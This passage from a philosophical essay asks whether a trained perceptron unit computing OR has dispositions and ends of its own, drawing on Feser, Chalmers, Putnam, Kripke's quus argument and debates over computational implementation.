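His categories suggest an answer. A genome belongs to an organism, which is a substance and develops in a certain way because of what it is. Its nature can therefore determine which sequences count as instructions and which changes count as damage, whether or not a biologist ever looks at it. A laptop belongs to no organism. Its silicon and copper have natures, but they would have the same natures in the ground, and nothing in them favors a word processor over a chess program, so the laptop's designers determine what counts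 as an instruction in it. For Feser, then, a cell could be following its own program while a laptop follows its designers' program, which reverses the usual picture of electronic computers as the clear cases and cells as computers only by comparison.

Preston would resist the first half. He thinks that if scientists come to say that natural systems compute, they will have extended the concept because of useful similarities, and they should not claim to have discovered that cells do what our machines do. Feser can reply that this is true only if nothing in a cell plays the role that designers play for a machine.

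The second half is weaker than it may appear. The argument from errors gives us a reason to believe in natural ends only where no one's purposes could set the standard. In a laptop, the designers' purposes can set it, so we need not suppose that the laptop has an end of its own. To show that it lacks one, Feser has to go back to his tests for substances.

Feser does not discuss a unit like the one that learned OR, but his tests apply to it easily enough. The unit does surprisingly well on the test of inner change, because its memory circuit rewrites the leaking charges many times a second, whereas a hammock cannot retie its own knots. The circuit needs electricity, but a vine also needs water and light. Aristotle's warning about the doctor who cures himself applies here, since the rewriting has to belong to the unit because of what the unit is. Feser would say that it belongs to the unit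 only because engineers put a rewriting circuit there.

The test of powers is more damaging. Everything the unit does follows from its transistors, its stored charges and the way they are connected. Molnar thought the unit's kind of power was real, but he would agree that it is nothing over and above the powers of its parts, connected as they are. Some ordinary chemicals are hard cases for this test, but the unit is not. If a substance must have irreducible powers, the unit is not a substance, and its end must be the trainer's.

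Training can also produce behavior that nobody wanted. Suppose a trainer cares only about the input (1, 0) and never thinks about (0, 1), but the correction changes the output for both. On Feser's scheme, the unit is for giving a 1 when the input is (1, 0). When the input is (0, 1), it gives a 1 without any end, just as the heap of dead vines holds back water, although the charges and the circuit are the same in both cases. This is consistent, but it shows that we cannot determine an imposed end by examining the device alone.

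### The reply to the claim that machines are intelligent

Feser (2026) applies his view to machine learning in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, a reply to a *Nature* article by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They say that current systems already have general intelligence, which they describe informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

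Feser finds three faults in this definition. If a "cognitive" task is one that requires intelligence, the definition is circular. It is also too broad, because it covers good imitations of intelligence, just as "yellowish metal" covers pyrite as well as gold. And it lists things that follow from intelligence, such as skill in mathematics and language, without saying what intelligence is. Similarly, being clear and liquid at room temperature follows from what water is, but heavy water has those properties too. He defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Oderberg also holds that thinking adds abstraction to the kind of directedness found in salt.

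Feser claims that we already know machines only simulate intelligence, because their designers built them only to simulate it. He compares them to stage magicians. However good Penn and Teller become, nobody wonders whether they have started doing real magic, since we know they use sleight of hand and illusion. A computer, he says, responds to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings. The letters of the word "love" usually go with the concept of love, so a program that is sensitive to the letters can produce what a person might write. He says this is as true of machine learning as of older programs. More data or a better algorithm may remove a mistake that gives a system away, but in his view this only improves the imitation.

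Feser's case therefore does not depend on whether a network makes mistakes or succeeds. Some of his readers asked which tasks a machine could never do if he were right. Another reader replied that the issue is what the machine is doing, regardless of how well it does it.

The comparison with magicians is imperfect, because a magician knows each step of the trick. The engineers who train a network choose its structure, its examples and the rule for correcting it, but not its weights. So we can't infer what the weights do just from the engineers' aim of imitating human writing. Feser can reply that this makes no difference, because the machine responds only to the weights' physical properties, whatever the weights are.

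But a neuron also responds only to physical properties, such as voltages and the concentration of certain chemicals. If that rules out understanding in a machine, it should also rule out understanding in a brain. Feser accepts this. He thinks that physical facts never determine a meaning, and that thought is therefore not physical. *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser 2012) takes one argument for this from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who asked what makes it true that a machine is adding and not computing a different function that has given the same results so far. The publisher's description of Feser's *Immortal Souls* lists the critique of artificial intelligence alongside the immateriality of the intellect, and Feser says that chapter 9 of the book is the detailed version of what he says about *Nature*. A materialist who accepted his premise about symbols would have to conclude that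 people don't understand anything either, and would more likely reject the premise.

The 2026 reply also does not address whether a machine's ends are imposed. In Feser's example, vines are directed at growing upward but understand nothing, so the reply leaves open whether a machine that understood nothing could have an end of its own, as a vine does. Feser's reasons for holding that a machine's ends are imposed are still the ones about substances and artifacts.

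### Two stones and a divine craftsman

The best-known kind of objection to those reasons compares two things that are exactly alike. In the comments on Feser's 2023 post, a hostile reader imagines breaking a large rock down to palm size to throw at a rabbit, then picking up another rock that wind and water had worn to the same size and shape. He asks how one can have a mysterious extra ingredient, a substantial form, that the other lacks.

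On Feser's theory, however, the vines in the hammock are still living vines, and a chipped stone is still stone, with the nature of stone. The chipping adds a new shape. According to a reply in the same comments, possibly by Feser himself, even the unchipped rock is an artifact once someone uses it to hunt, just as the chipped one is. Flying through the air and killing rabbits is no part of a rock's natural end, so it doesn't matter whether the hunter breaks the rock or just picks it up.

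This deals with the mysterious ingredient, but it uses "artifact" more loosely than Feser's definition, which required someone to arrange natural things for an end. The hunter who picks up a rock has arranged nothing. Preston's division is better. On it, a tree trunk can become a table, or a beach stone a paperweight, because people use it as one, while a real chair is a chair because someone designed it to be. The worn rock is like the paperweight and the chipped rock is like the chair. The two rocks differ in their history, which is all an imposed end requires.

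A reader of Feser's 2016 post raised a harder case, a calculator that comes together by chance in a universe without life. If something bumped its keys so that it displayed 6 after 2 + 4, the reader would still call that a computation. Another reader replied that the calculator computes only if someone means something by its changes, and that it is not enough that they happen to agree with the rules of arithmetic. Feser would have to class the chance calculator with the heap of vines, as an aggregate that behaves as if it could add, even though it might match one from a shop atom for atom. Molnar, by contrast, thought his self-programming palm-print reader would represent its owner's palm even if it had come together by accident.

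Another objection comes from Feser's own side, in Gaine's *God is an Artificer*, a reply published with Feser's 2016 paper. Feser concludes that natural objects are not a kind of artifact, so God does not relate to them as a craftsman does to his products. Gaine points out that Aquinas did compare God to a craftsman and called natural things, in a certain way, God's artifacts. A human craftsman works on existing material and can give it only an accidental form. On Aquinas's view, God creates a thing from nothing, and so can give it a substantial form and an end of its own.

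Gaine offers this as a clarification, and he agrees that natural objects should not be confused with human artifacts. But if he is right, having a maker does not by itself make a thing's ends imposed. That depends on whether the maker gave the thing a nature or only arranged materials that already had natures. So Feser cannot conclude that a computer's ends are imposed just because engineers built it. He also needs the claim that the engineers only arranged materials.

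## The case that a trained machine has dispositions of its own

Feser's opponents can accept the undisputed fact that engineers arranged the materials of the unit that learned OR and still argue that its disposition is its own. They can compare training to magnetizing a steel needle. A person gives the needle its power, but the power then belongs to the needle, which turns north whether or not anyone remembers who magnetized it. Likewise, the trainer causes the unit to have a disposition, and from then on the disposition is a fact about the unit.

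Feser might allow this for the needle, because magnetism is one of iron's natural powers, but still resist it for OR. If Searle is right that things compute only relative to someone who interprets them, the unit may be disposed only to change voltages. So the case for machine dispositions has to start with implementation, the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the mathematical theory of computation leaves this relation out because it deals with computation in the abstract.

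### Putnam's rock

If everything implements every computation, then it means nothing to say that a machine is disposed to compute OR. Hilary Putnam defended a claim close to this in 1988. He argued that every ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton that takes no inputs. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that fixes which state comes next. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's argument and answers it.

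Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. From 12:00 to 12:07, radiation and gravity from outside keep changing a rock slightly, so its exact physical condition never repeats. It is in condition s₁ during the first minute, s₂ during the second, and so on to s₇. If A means "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B means "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. If running the right computation were enough for having a mind, rocks would have minds, and Putnam concluded that a computational theory of the mind cannot be right.

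Chalmers objects that Putnam considers only what the rock happened to do. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition outside Putnam's list, and A would not have led to B. The automaton may also have states that never come up in this run. If its rule includes a transition from C to D, nothing in the rock corresponds to that transition. Chalmers doesn't rely on the complaint that "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" is not a natural state, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule it out.

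He therefore requires more of a system that implements an automaton. Its physical states must match the automaton's states so that the system would follow every transition in the automaton's table. If the table takes C to D, a system in the state that matches C would go into the state that matches D, however it got there. If the automaton has inputs and outputs, the system must go into the right next state and give the right output for every combination of state and input, including combinations that never occur.

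Suppose someone switches on the trained unit, applies the voltages for (0, 1), sees the output go high and then smashes the unit. It was still true that (0, 0) would have given a low output, just as salt that never touches water is still soluble. Chalmers writes of conditionals and laws, not dispositions, but a requirement about what a thing would do in circumstances that may never arise is a requirement about its dispositions. *Miscomputing Individualistically* makes this connection explicit by treating computational explanation as a special form of dispositional explanation. We explain what a computer does with an input partly by the structure of its dispositions, as we explain what salt does in water partly by its solubility.

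### Clocks, dials and separate parts

Chalmers then finds that his requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that runs reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays at whatever setting someone gives it. We can match the clock's states at the first dial setting with the automaton's run from A, and its states at the second setting with the run from C. These transitions are reliable, so the object implements the automaton. He attributes this to the automata having no inputs. Such an automaton can only follow a fixed series of states that ends in a loop, and a clock can do the same.

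Inputs allow the series to branch, but a similar trick still works for any device that records its inputs. For example, one machine might always output 0, while another checks whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and a list of its past inputs, it meets the conditions for implementing the second, although it has never tested whether a number is prime.

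To exclude such cases, he uses automata whose states have several components, and requires each component to match a separate region of the physical system. The components must be able to vary independently, and every combination of them must lead to the right transition.

The unit that learned OR shows how much this requires. Its three stored numbers occupy twelve capacitors, which allow 4,096 patterns of charge. With four possible inputs, there are 16,384 combinations, and the circuit has to respond correctly in all of them, though it may encounter only a few. For OR, the bias must be zero or below and each weight must be large enough to outweigh it, which is true of 140 of the 4,096 patterns. A device that stored the four answers of OR and looked up the right one would match the trained unit's outputs, but it would have no weights that could vary and no sums that depended on them. The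 two devices differ in what they would do if someone altered their contents, and this difference doesn't depend on how anyone describes them.

Chalmers admits that the account still has gaps. A system could pass the test trivially if every component kept a complete record of all the components at the previous step. With three components, the system would triple in size at each step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, which is physically impossible. He would still like to rule out such a system in principle, perhaps by requiring the same mechanism to underlie each transition. The requirement of separate regions, by contrast, seems too strict for ordinary computers, which may move a stored number from one part of memory to another while a program runs.

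Even so, he thinks his account defeats Searle's claim that a wall runs WordStar, because the wall's molecules would not make the transitions that the program would make in other circumstances. He grants that computation is observer-relative in a weak sense. Most systems implement more than one automaton, and an observer can choose which to mention, much as one can describe a knife as sharp or as heavy. The observer doesn't make either description true. This is a better reply to the wall example than to Searle's argument about symbols, since someone still has to decide that a high voltage counts as 1. His account does establish that the pattern of transitions to which people attach the digits doesn't depend on an observer.

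### Idle parts

Some philosophers think that such conditionals can't matter to the mind. In 1989, Tim Maudlin imagined blocking a connection in an idle part of a computer. One of the conditionals would become false, so the machine would no longer implement the same automaton, though its activity would be unchanged. If consciousness consisted in implementing the automaton, blocking an unused connection could end it, which is hard to believe. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) returns to Putnam's procedure and defends the weaker result that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, the series of states the automaton actually goes through.

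Chalmers had already accepted that a rock can match a trace. If Bishop and Maudlin are right, the conditionals are irrelevant to consciousness, which is a problem for a computational theory of consciousness. Their arguments don't threaten the claim that the unit has dispositions, because a trace leaves dispositions out. A rock and a trained unit might go through matching states for seven minutes and still differ in what they would have done with another input.

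Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep the computational theory of consciousness by changing the account of implementation. He says the theory faces a problem because consciousness depends on a system's activity, while computation depends on its structure, some of which is idle. On his dispositional theory, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that implements the program. Idle parts are then unnecessary, and a system can implement a program on some inputs without implementing it on all of them.

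Suppose a fault forces the trained unit's output low when both inputs are high. The unit no longer implements OR by Chalmers's standard, but by Klein's it can still do so for the other three inputs. We usually speak of powers in Klein's way. For example, we call a liquid a solvent for the plastics it dissolves, even if there are others it doesn't.

The reference to intrinsic properties also helps with the case of the untrained AND unit that gives the outputs of OR only because a technician rewrites its weights in time. Chalmers mentions only in passing that one might have to exclude extraordinary surroundings. If computing depends on changes in the unit's own material, there is a reason to exclude the technician, because the rewriting is not part of the unit.

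In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla (2016) does not accept this way of setting up the problem. He contrasts his view with the approach of Putnam and Chalmers, and holds that a system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it. But he too requires the system to move reliably between its computational states as the model's instructions specify, and whether it does so reliably depends on more than what it does on one occasion.

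### Why the charges are there

A critic could grant all of this and say that a trained unit merely behaves in agreement with a procedure, as everything does. A stone rolling down a mountain agrees with a procedure that ends at the bottom. Dennett accepts that every process is algorithmic, while Searle thinks we decide which processes to treat as algorithms. In *Real Algorithms*, Bolender seeks a middle position, on which a process follows an algorithm if it agrees with the algorithm and has the function of producing the algorithm's end result. On this view, the heart follows a procedure for pumping blood, but not one for making thumping sounds.

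Searle's answer is that we call pumping the heart's function only because we value survival. If people cared most about glorifying God with thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one.

An example about clay persuades Bolender to concede that the ordinary idea of a function involves value. Some clay crystals have a structure that tends to dam streams. The resulting pools dry out, the wind carries the dust to other streams, and crystals with that structure multiply. The structure has spread because it makes dams, yet few people would say that making dams is its function, because damming is not good for anything. So he proposes to replace the ordinary idea with a purely causal one from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which a thing has a function if it has a certain effect and is there because it has that effect. Hearts, for example, are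 there because they pump, not because they thump. Bolender accepts that the clay's structure also has a function in this sense, as does a stick in a stream that stays pinned to a rock by the backwash it creates. His functions set no standard, so nothing has gone wrong if the stick breaks free.

Bolender doesn't discuss machine learning, but training fits his definition well. The perceptron rule changes the weights only when the output is wrong. Suppose that after the correction the trainer presents all four inputs and the rule changes nothing. The charges then remain in place because they produce the outputs of OR, and this would still be true if everyone forgot the training. It was not yet true just after the correction, because the new charges had not produced any output. If the trainer had never presented (0, 1), the output for (0, 1) would not be part of the reason the charges are there.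 Feser's account of imposed ends also separates the two outputs, but it does so by what the trainer wanted, while Bolender's idea does so by what happened to the weights.

This gives the unit more than a disposition, but it depends on the unit's history. A unit that formed by chance and responded to every input as the trained one does would not be following the algorithm in Bolender's sense. He also calls his reply to Searle partial, because computing requires symbols as well as an algorithm, and he leaves others to explain how physical states come to have content.

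### Keys, locks and power cables

The technician doesn't belong to the unit, but engineers, wiring and a power supply also contribute to what a normal unit can do. If a normal unit's disposition to answer OR depends on them, one might doubt that the disposition is its own.

Jennifer McKitrick, who criticized Kroll's account of directedness, has argued that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that two exactly similar things can differ in them because their surroundings differ. Her examples include weight, since an object weighs less on the Moon although nothing in it has changed, and vulnerability, since a town becomes less vulnerable when an army arrives to defend it. Another example is a key's power to open a particular door.

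Molnar could treat the key as he treated the pillar boxes. He would say that it has only the power to turn locks of a certain shape, and that the phrase "the power to open my front door" happens to fit it because my front door has such a lock. McKitrick rejects replies of this kind. The key's shape helps to explain why it opens the door, but the key keeps its shape when it loses the power to open the door, so the shape and the power can't be the same.

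We can test the unit in the same way, by asking whether an exact copy in different surroundings would have the disposition too.

| Disposition | Would an exact copy elsewhere have it? |
|---|---|
| The key turns any lock of a certain shape | Yes |
| The key opens my front door | Only if the door still has the right lock |
| The unit's output goes high when it has power and someone applies the voltages for (1, 0) | Yes |
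| The unit switches on the hall lamp | Only if someone has wired it to the lamp |
| The unit answers 1 when at least one input is 1 | Only if people there count high voltages as 1 |

In the third row, the power supply is part of the stimulus, just as water is part of the stimulus for salt's solubility. But unplugging the unit stops it from exercising its disposition and also destroys the disposition, because nothing then rewrites the leaking charges. A unit locked in a cupboard keeps its disposition to compute OR only if it stays plugged in or its memory can trap charge for years.

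That makes the disposition fragile, but a soap bubble's power to reflect light is also fragile, and it still belongs to the bubble. So the unit has an intrinsic disposition to produce a certain pattern of voltages. Its disposition to compute OR on 1s and 0s is extrinsic at best. On McKitrick's view, that disposition is no less real for being extrinsic, and it still belongs to the unit rather than the engineers, just as the power to open the door belongs to the key rather than the locksmith. Molnar would recognize only the intrinsic disposition.

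### Deep Blue and the word "cat"

Philosophers of dispositions have begun to write about artificial intelligence. William Bauer, whose account of directedness the earlier sections describe, edited a collection called *Artificial Dispositions* with Anna Marmodoro. Its eighth chapter, *Powerful Qualities, Phenomenal Properties, and AI* (Coates, 2023), describes how designers build physical systems in which each step of an algorithm is a disposition to move from one state to another. Together these determine the system's observable dispositions, such as the disposition of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to reply to a move with an appropriate one.

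Coates holds that in machine learning, too, each output results from a system of specific dispositions. Nobody programs the particular outputs of a trained system, and often nobody can predict them. But the system is disposed to build a certain model from certain data, and then to give certain outputs when the model receives new inputs.

The rest of Coates's chapter develops a picture on which people differ deeply from any computer. Pain, on this picture, is a quality whose nature is how it feels. A person also has a general power to act for reasons, an idea from the British philosopher E. J. Lowe. This power doesn't consist of particular responses to particular stimuli. Pain is a reason to make it stop because of how it feels, so someone in pain who has this power is disposed to take a painkiller. In a computer, specific dispositions come first and determine everything else. Few materialists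 would accept that people have a general power of the kind Lowe describes. But the chapter shows that a philosopher can doubt that computers could have minds like ours and still take it for granted that they have dispositions.

Kimpton-Nye (2025) says more explicitly, in *Algorithmic AI Consciousness*, that the input-output rules on which AI systems rest "just are dispositions". A language model, which predicts the next words of a text, assigns the word "cat" a numerical code and a position in a space where nearby words have similar meanings. He sees no difference in kind between the model's disposition to do this and a vase's disposition to shatter.

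To support this claim, Kimpton-Nye needs an account of implementation such as Chalmers's, even if he doesn't think consciousness requires all the causal structure that Chalmers emphasizes. Only a thing that implements a language model's rules has the dispositions. If someone wrote out the rules on paper, the paper would not be disposed to do anything with the word "cat".

His own aim is to remove an objection to conscious AI. If feelings are not dispositions, a system that consists entirely of dispositions might seem unable to have feelings. He replies that dispositions can give rise to properties that are not dispositions. On one view of physics, the basic properties of particles are all dispositions, yet particles can form a sphere, and geometry defines a sphere without mentioning what it would do. He suggests that feelings could possibly arise in a similar way and then help to make the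 underlying dispositions what they are. This is less persuasive for feelings, because we can see why particles in certain positions form a sphere but not why a series of transitions would be painful.

A skeptic might object that attributing a disposition to a machine says very little about it. *Dispositions and Powers* (Friend and Kimpton-Nye 2023) distinguishes the relatively uncontroversial properties that a thing has whenever it is disposed in a certain way from hypothetical properties that philosophers posit to explain its behavior, and reserves the word "power" for the second kind. The unit has a disposition in the uncontroversial sense, but so does a heap of sand that is disposed to slide. The more interesting claim is that something real in the unit explains its outputs.

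Alexander Bird's view of larger-scale properties supports a modest form of that claim. Kimpton-Nye reports that Bird believes in powers at the level of particles but thinks the nature of a larger-scale property may lie in its structure. Bird's example is aromaticity, which certain ring-shaped molecules have because of how their atoms share electrons. Aromaticity explains why a current can flow around the ring, so it is a real property, although chemists define it by structure and not by what it does. By the same reasoning, the real property in the trained unit would be its pattern of charges and connections, which explains why the output goes high. Someone who prefers Bird's view can say that training changed the unit's structure and that the disposition followed, which still places the explanation inside the unit.

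### Which thing has the disposition

If a disposition is real, something must have it, and "the machine" is a vague answer. Olson (2019) says in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence* that philosophers have long asked whether a computer could produce thinking but have hardly asked what would be doing the thinking. The thinker could be the hardware or some part of it, the program, or something else. The same question arises for dispositions, though some of the answers are easier to judge.

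The program is a poor candidate for the thing that has the dispositions. A program in the usual sense is a sequence of instructions, which exists before anyone runs it and can run on many computers at once. Olson argues that if the program did the thinking, the same thinker could be happy on your computer and unhappy on mine. A list of weights has similar problems. The numbers 2, 1 and −0.5 cannot raise a voltage. If someone copies them into a thousand units, there are a thousand dispositions, and damage to one unit does not affect the others.

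One might instead choose the electrical events that happen while the program runs as what has the dispositions. Olson thinks that saying a bundle of thoughts thinks is like saying that dances dance. A simpler problem for dispositions is that the unit is disposed to answer (1, 0) while it waits for an input, before the events of the computation have occurred.

Olson considers the hardware the best answer, despite its problems. Many people feel that running an intelligent program would create a new thinker, that erasing the data would destroy it, and that copying the data to another computer could move it there. None of this is true of a piece of hardware. But these problems hardly arise for the unit. When it changes from AND to OR, nobody is tempted to say that a new object has replaced it, just as magnetizing a needle doesn't produce a second needle. If someone copies its weights to another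 unit, that unit acquires a similar disposition, and we needn't suppose that anything moved from one to the other.

It is harder to say which parts of the hardware to include. Nobody would count the keyboard as part of a thinking computer. Olson argues that it is absurd to say a thinker consists of just the parts directly involved in its thinking. Seeing and remembering use different parts of the brain, so the thing that sees a face would not be the thing that remembers the name. He also objects to the looser view that many overlapping things all do the thinking. A thing does not share its mass, shape and temperature with the larger things that contain it in this way, so thought would be suspiciously unlike other real properties.

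An object and its parts often share a disposition. A knife and its blade can both cut, and sharing this power doesn't make it any less real. So the unit, the circuit board that holds it and the whole computer could all be disposed to give the outputs of OR. Whatever has this disposition must include the twelve capacitors and the circuits that read the weights, add and compare, but it need not include the trainer. Without the capacitors, the unit is set for no particular function.

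Engineers may spread a large network's weights over many chips, and one chip may serve several networks in turn, so no single chip has the network's learned behavior. Chalmers considers a similar case, a computer that runs two intelligent programs at once, and suggests ascribing a mind to the pair of a system and an automaton. Dispositions don't require such pairs, since one thing can have many dispositions. But the network's disposition would belong to a scattered collection of chips connected by cables. An organism has a better claim to be one thing. Olson discusses a principle on which an organism's parts are whatever its life takes up and maintains, and he says that nothing like this could apply to a computer. Someone who thinks that only a single natural thing can have a disposition will therefore say that the chips have the network's disposition jointly, as the players in an orchestra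 jointly have the power to perform a symphony.

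## Whether a circuit's dispositions fix its function and its errors

Someone could accept that the trained unit has dispositions of its own and still deny that OR is its end. If the unit is for OR, something has to make OR its function rather than another, and there has to be a difference between a right output and a mistake. The unit's builders and trainer could supply both. The dispute is whether its dispositions could supply them alone.

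### One gate under two labels

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, discusses an example from the philosopher Mark Sprevak. A gate receives either 0 or 5 volts on each of two inputs. Its output is 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. Someone who counts 5 volts as 1 and 0 volts as 0 will call it an AND gate. Someone who counts 5 volts as 0 and 0 volts as 1 will call it an OR gate, because its output is then 0 only when both inputs are 0.

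We can relabel the trained unit in the same way:

| Input voltages | Output before training | Output after training | After training, high as 1 | After training, high as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | low | (0, 0) gives 0 | (1, 1) gives 1 |
| low, high | low | high | (0, 1) gives 1 | (1, 0) gives 0 |
| high, low | low | high | (1, 0) gives 1 | (0, 1) gives 0 |
| high, high | high | high | (1, 1) gives 1 | (0, 0) gives 0 |

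The correction that turned the unit from an AND gate into an OR gate also turned it, under the reversed labels, from an OR gate into an AND gate. The trainer presented (1, 0) and wanted a 1. A colleague using the reversed labels would say that she presented (0, 1) and wanted a 0, which is a sensible correction for turning an OR gate into an AND gate.

Most gates have this problem. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, find it in 12 of the 16 functions of two inputs. The other four only copy or reverse one of the inputs. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, call the problem interpretative indeterminacy and find it outside logic as well. A device that adds 1 and 2 to get 3 also multiplies 2 by 4 to get 8, if we take each number x in the device to stand for 2ˣ. Slide rules worked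 this way. The user added two lengths, and because the marks followed a logarithmic scale, the total length gave a product.

The unit's behavior is still definite. Suppose each input goes high when a door opens, and a high output lights a lamp. One guard checks the lamp to see whether either door is open, and another checks it to see whether both are closed. The first uses the unit as OR, applied to open doors, and the second uses it as AND, applied to closed doors, but they always agree about whether the lamp is lit. So anyone who thinks the unit has an end of its own should say that the end is the pattern of voltages, and that "OR" and "AND" are two names for it. This fits Molnar's treatment of the pillar boxes.

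### Which voltages count as the same

Even the pattern is sometimes open to dispute. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a device that distinguishes three ranges of voltage. Its output is 7–10 volts if exactly one input is in that range, 0–3 volts if both inputs are at 0–3 volts, and 4–6 volts in every other case. If we count only 7–10 volts as high, the output is high when exactly one input is high (XOR). If we count everything from 4 volts up as high, the output is high when at least one input is high (OR), as in the trained unit. Reversing the labels cannot turn XOR into OR, so this is a different problem, which they call functional indeterminacy. It arises from how we group the voltages, before anyone assigns a 1 or a 0.

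Chalmers accepts that such a device performs several computations at once, but most of the other philosophers whom Papayannopoulos and colleagues survey want to single one out. Shagrir argues in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that we have to consider what the device's states represent. Gualtiero Piccinini looks instead at how the device interacts with its immediate surroundings. A lamp that needs 4 volts would light whenever at least one input is at 4 volts or more, while a lamp that needs 7 volts would light only when exactly one input is at 7 volts or more. The lamp would then determine whether the device computes OR or XOR. But an exact copy of the device with a different lamp would compute something else, so the device's function would be extrinsic, like a key's power to open a particular door.

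Dewhurst thinks the device's own voltages are enough to settle which computation it performs. The device responds in a definite way to three kinds of input, and the OR and XOR descriptions each leave out some of what it does. He makes a similar point about Sprevak's gate by comparing it with one that outputs 5 volts when at least one input is at 5 volts. We can't say which of the two is the AND gate until someone assigns 1s and 0s, but the gates respond differently to the same voltages. Dewhurst thinks this difference is all we need to say which computation each gate performs, and that its logical function is a separate question.

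He admits that, on this view, perhaps no two machines ever perform the same computation, because any two differ physically in some way and it is unclear which differences a theory of computation may ignore. Fresco and Miłkowski think he concedes too much. They deny that a gate whose low range starts at 0.11 volts computes something different from one whose low range starts at 0.1 volts. They propose to compare devices by how many kinds of digit they process, how many processors they have, and how their outputs depend on their inputs. By this test, a gate that runs on water could be equivalent to an electrical one.

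The test does not determine which electrical gate the water gate is equivalent to. If we exchange "high" and "low" throughout, Sprevak's gate becomes the one Dewhurst compares it with, so a water gate that matches either of them matches both until something settles which water pressure corresponds to which voltage. Fresco and Miłkowski say that whether a gate counts as AND or OR depends partly on how the larger system uses it, and the comparison between water and electricity seems to depend on that use too.

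The trained unit has only two ranges of voltage, so it raises only the milder problem of labels. Its dispositions determine a pattern of outputs, but we choose the pattern's name. The pattern alone, however, does not distinguish right outputs from wrong ones.

### Adding and quadding

The best-known argument on this point comes from Kripke. In his book on Wittgenstein, he defines an odd function called quus:

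- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you answer 125 when someone asks you for 68 + 57. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so the correct answer is 5. Every sum you have done fits his suggestion. If you have added larger numbers, he can replace 57 with a number larger than any you have used.

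Kripke hinted in a footnote at what this implies for machines and developed the point in unpublished lectures. Jeff Buechner (2012), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, presents it as a corollary of Kripke's case against explaining what people mean in terms of their dispositions. Feser relied on Buechner's exposition when he took up the argument. A machine that answers 5 to 68 + 57 could be a broken adder or a working quadder, and one that answers 125 could be a working adder or a broken quadder. Whether an output is a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running, and that is what we were trying to find out.

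The fault that forces the trained unit's output low when both inputs are high creates the same problem as quus without any large numbers. OR has only four possible inputs, and a technician could test them all in a few seconds. The faulty unit's output is high when exactly one input is high, which is XOR, a function that no setting of the weights could have produced. So we could describe the unit as an OR gate that gets one answer in four wrong, or as an XOR gate that gets all four right. Its dispositions are the same under both descriptions. Reversing the labels does not help, because the output for two high inputs is then wrong for AND and right for "both inputs are the same".

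Finite memory has a similar effect. In the memory described earlier, four bits hold a count of halves, which covers the numbers from −4 to 3.5. An adder that stored its results this way would give −4 as the sum of 2 and 2, because 0100 plus 0100 is 1000, the code for −4. We could call this a failure to add or a success at wraparound arithmetic, which programmers sometimes want. A computer scientist who commented on Feser's post concluded that all practical machines quadd, because each one eventually runs out of bits.

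### Predicting every output

Other readers of the post thought the argument plainly wrong. They said that anyone who understands a computer can work out from its wiring what it will do with inputs it has never received. One of them, a former programmer, said that if we found a calculator on another planet, we could certainly tell whether it was an adder or a quadder.

A machine's physical structure, as well as its past outputs, is evidence of what it will do. A circuit that compares its inputs with 57 and switches to a fixed answer has parts that an ordinary adder lacks. Someone who finds no such parts in the alien calculator can be confident that it will not switch to answering 5. So if the question is what the machine is disposed to do, physical knowledge can answer it.

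But with complete physical knowledge, we could predict the errors along with everything else, including that the small adder will give −4 and that the faulty unit's output will be low when both inputs are high. To classify these outputs as errors, we have to compare them with some function, and the prediction does not determine which one. A circuit that seems to be an adder could even be a quadder that lacks its comparison with 57 because of a manufacturing defect. We would rightly think this unlikely, but we would be relying on what people, or aliens, tend to build.

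Defining errors as the outputs of a broken part already assumes a standard for what counts as broken. A commenter pointed out that a fuse blows by design, although in most components the same event would be damage. Defining an error as an output the machine would not have given if it had been working properly is circular, as Feser reports from Buechner, because we have to know what function the machine is for before we can say what it would do when working properly.

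In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Edward Stabler (1987) argued that the usual account of how physical systems compute functions survives Kripke's criticisms and need not be circular. If he is right, we may be able to say that the unit computed OR last week and computes XOR today, but that alone would not make the change a deterioration. Kripke's argument is still in use. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) maintains that nothing physical can objectively follow a rule of logic or mathematics in virtue of its physical properties alone.

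### Ross and the definiteness of thought

Feser's main interest in Kripke's argument is what it implies about people. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defends an argument that Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, built partly on quus:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. Therefore, no formal thinking is a physical process.

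Formal thinking, the kind people do in mathematics and logic, is determinate if there is a fact about exactly which operation the thinker is performing, such as adding rather than quadding. Ross defends the first premise by arguing that denying it is self-defeating, since anyone who argues that nobody ever definitely follows a rule of inference has to follow one in the argument. For the second premise, he relies on Kripke's skeptic, who he thinks would be right if physical facts were the only facts.

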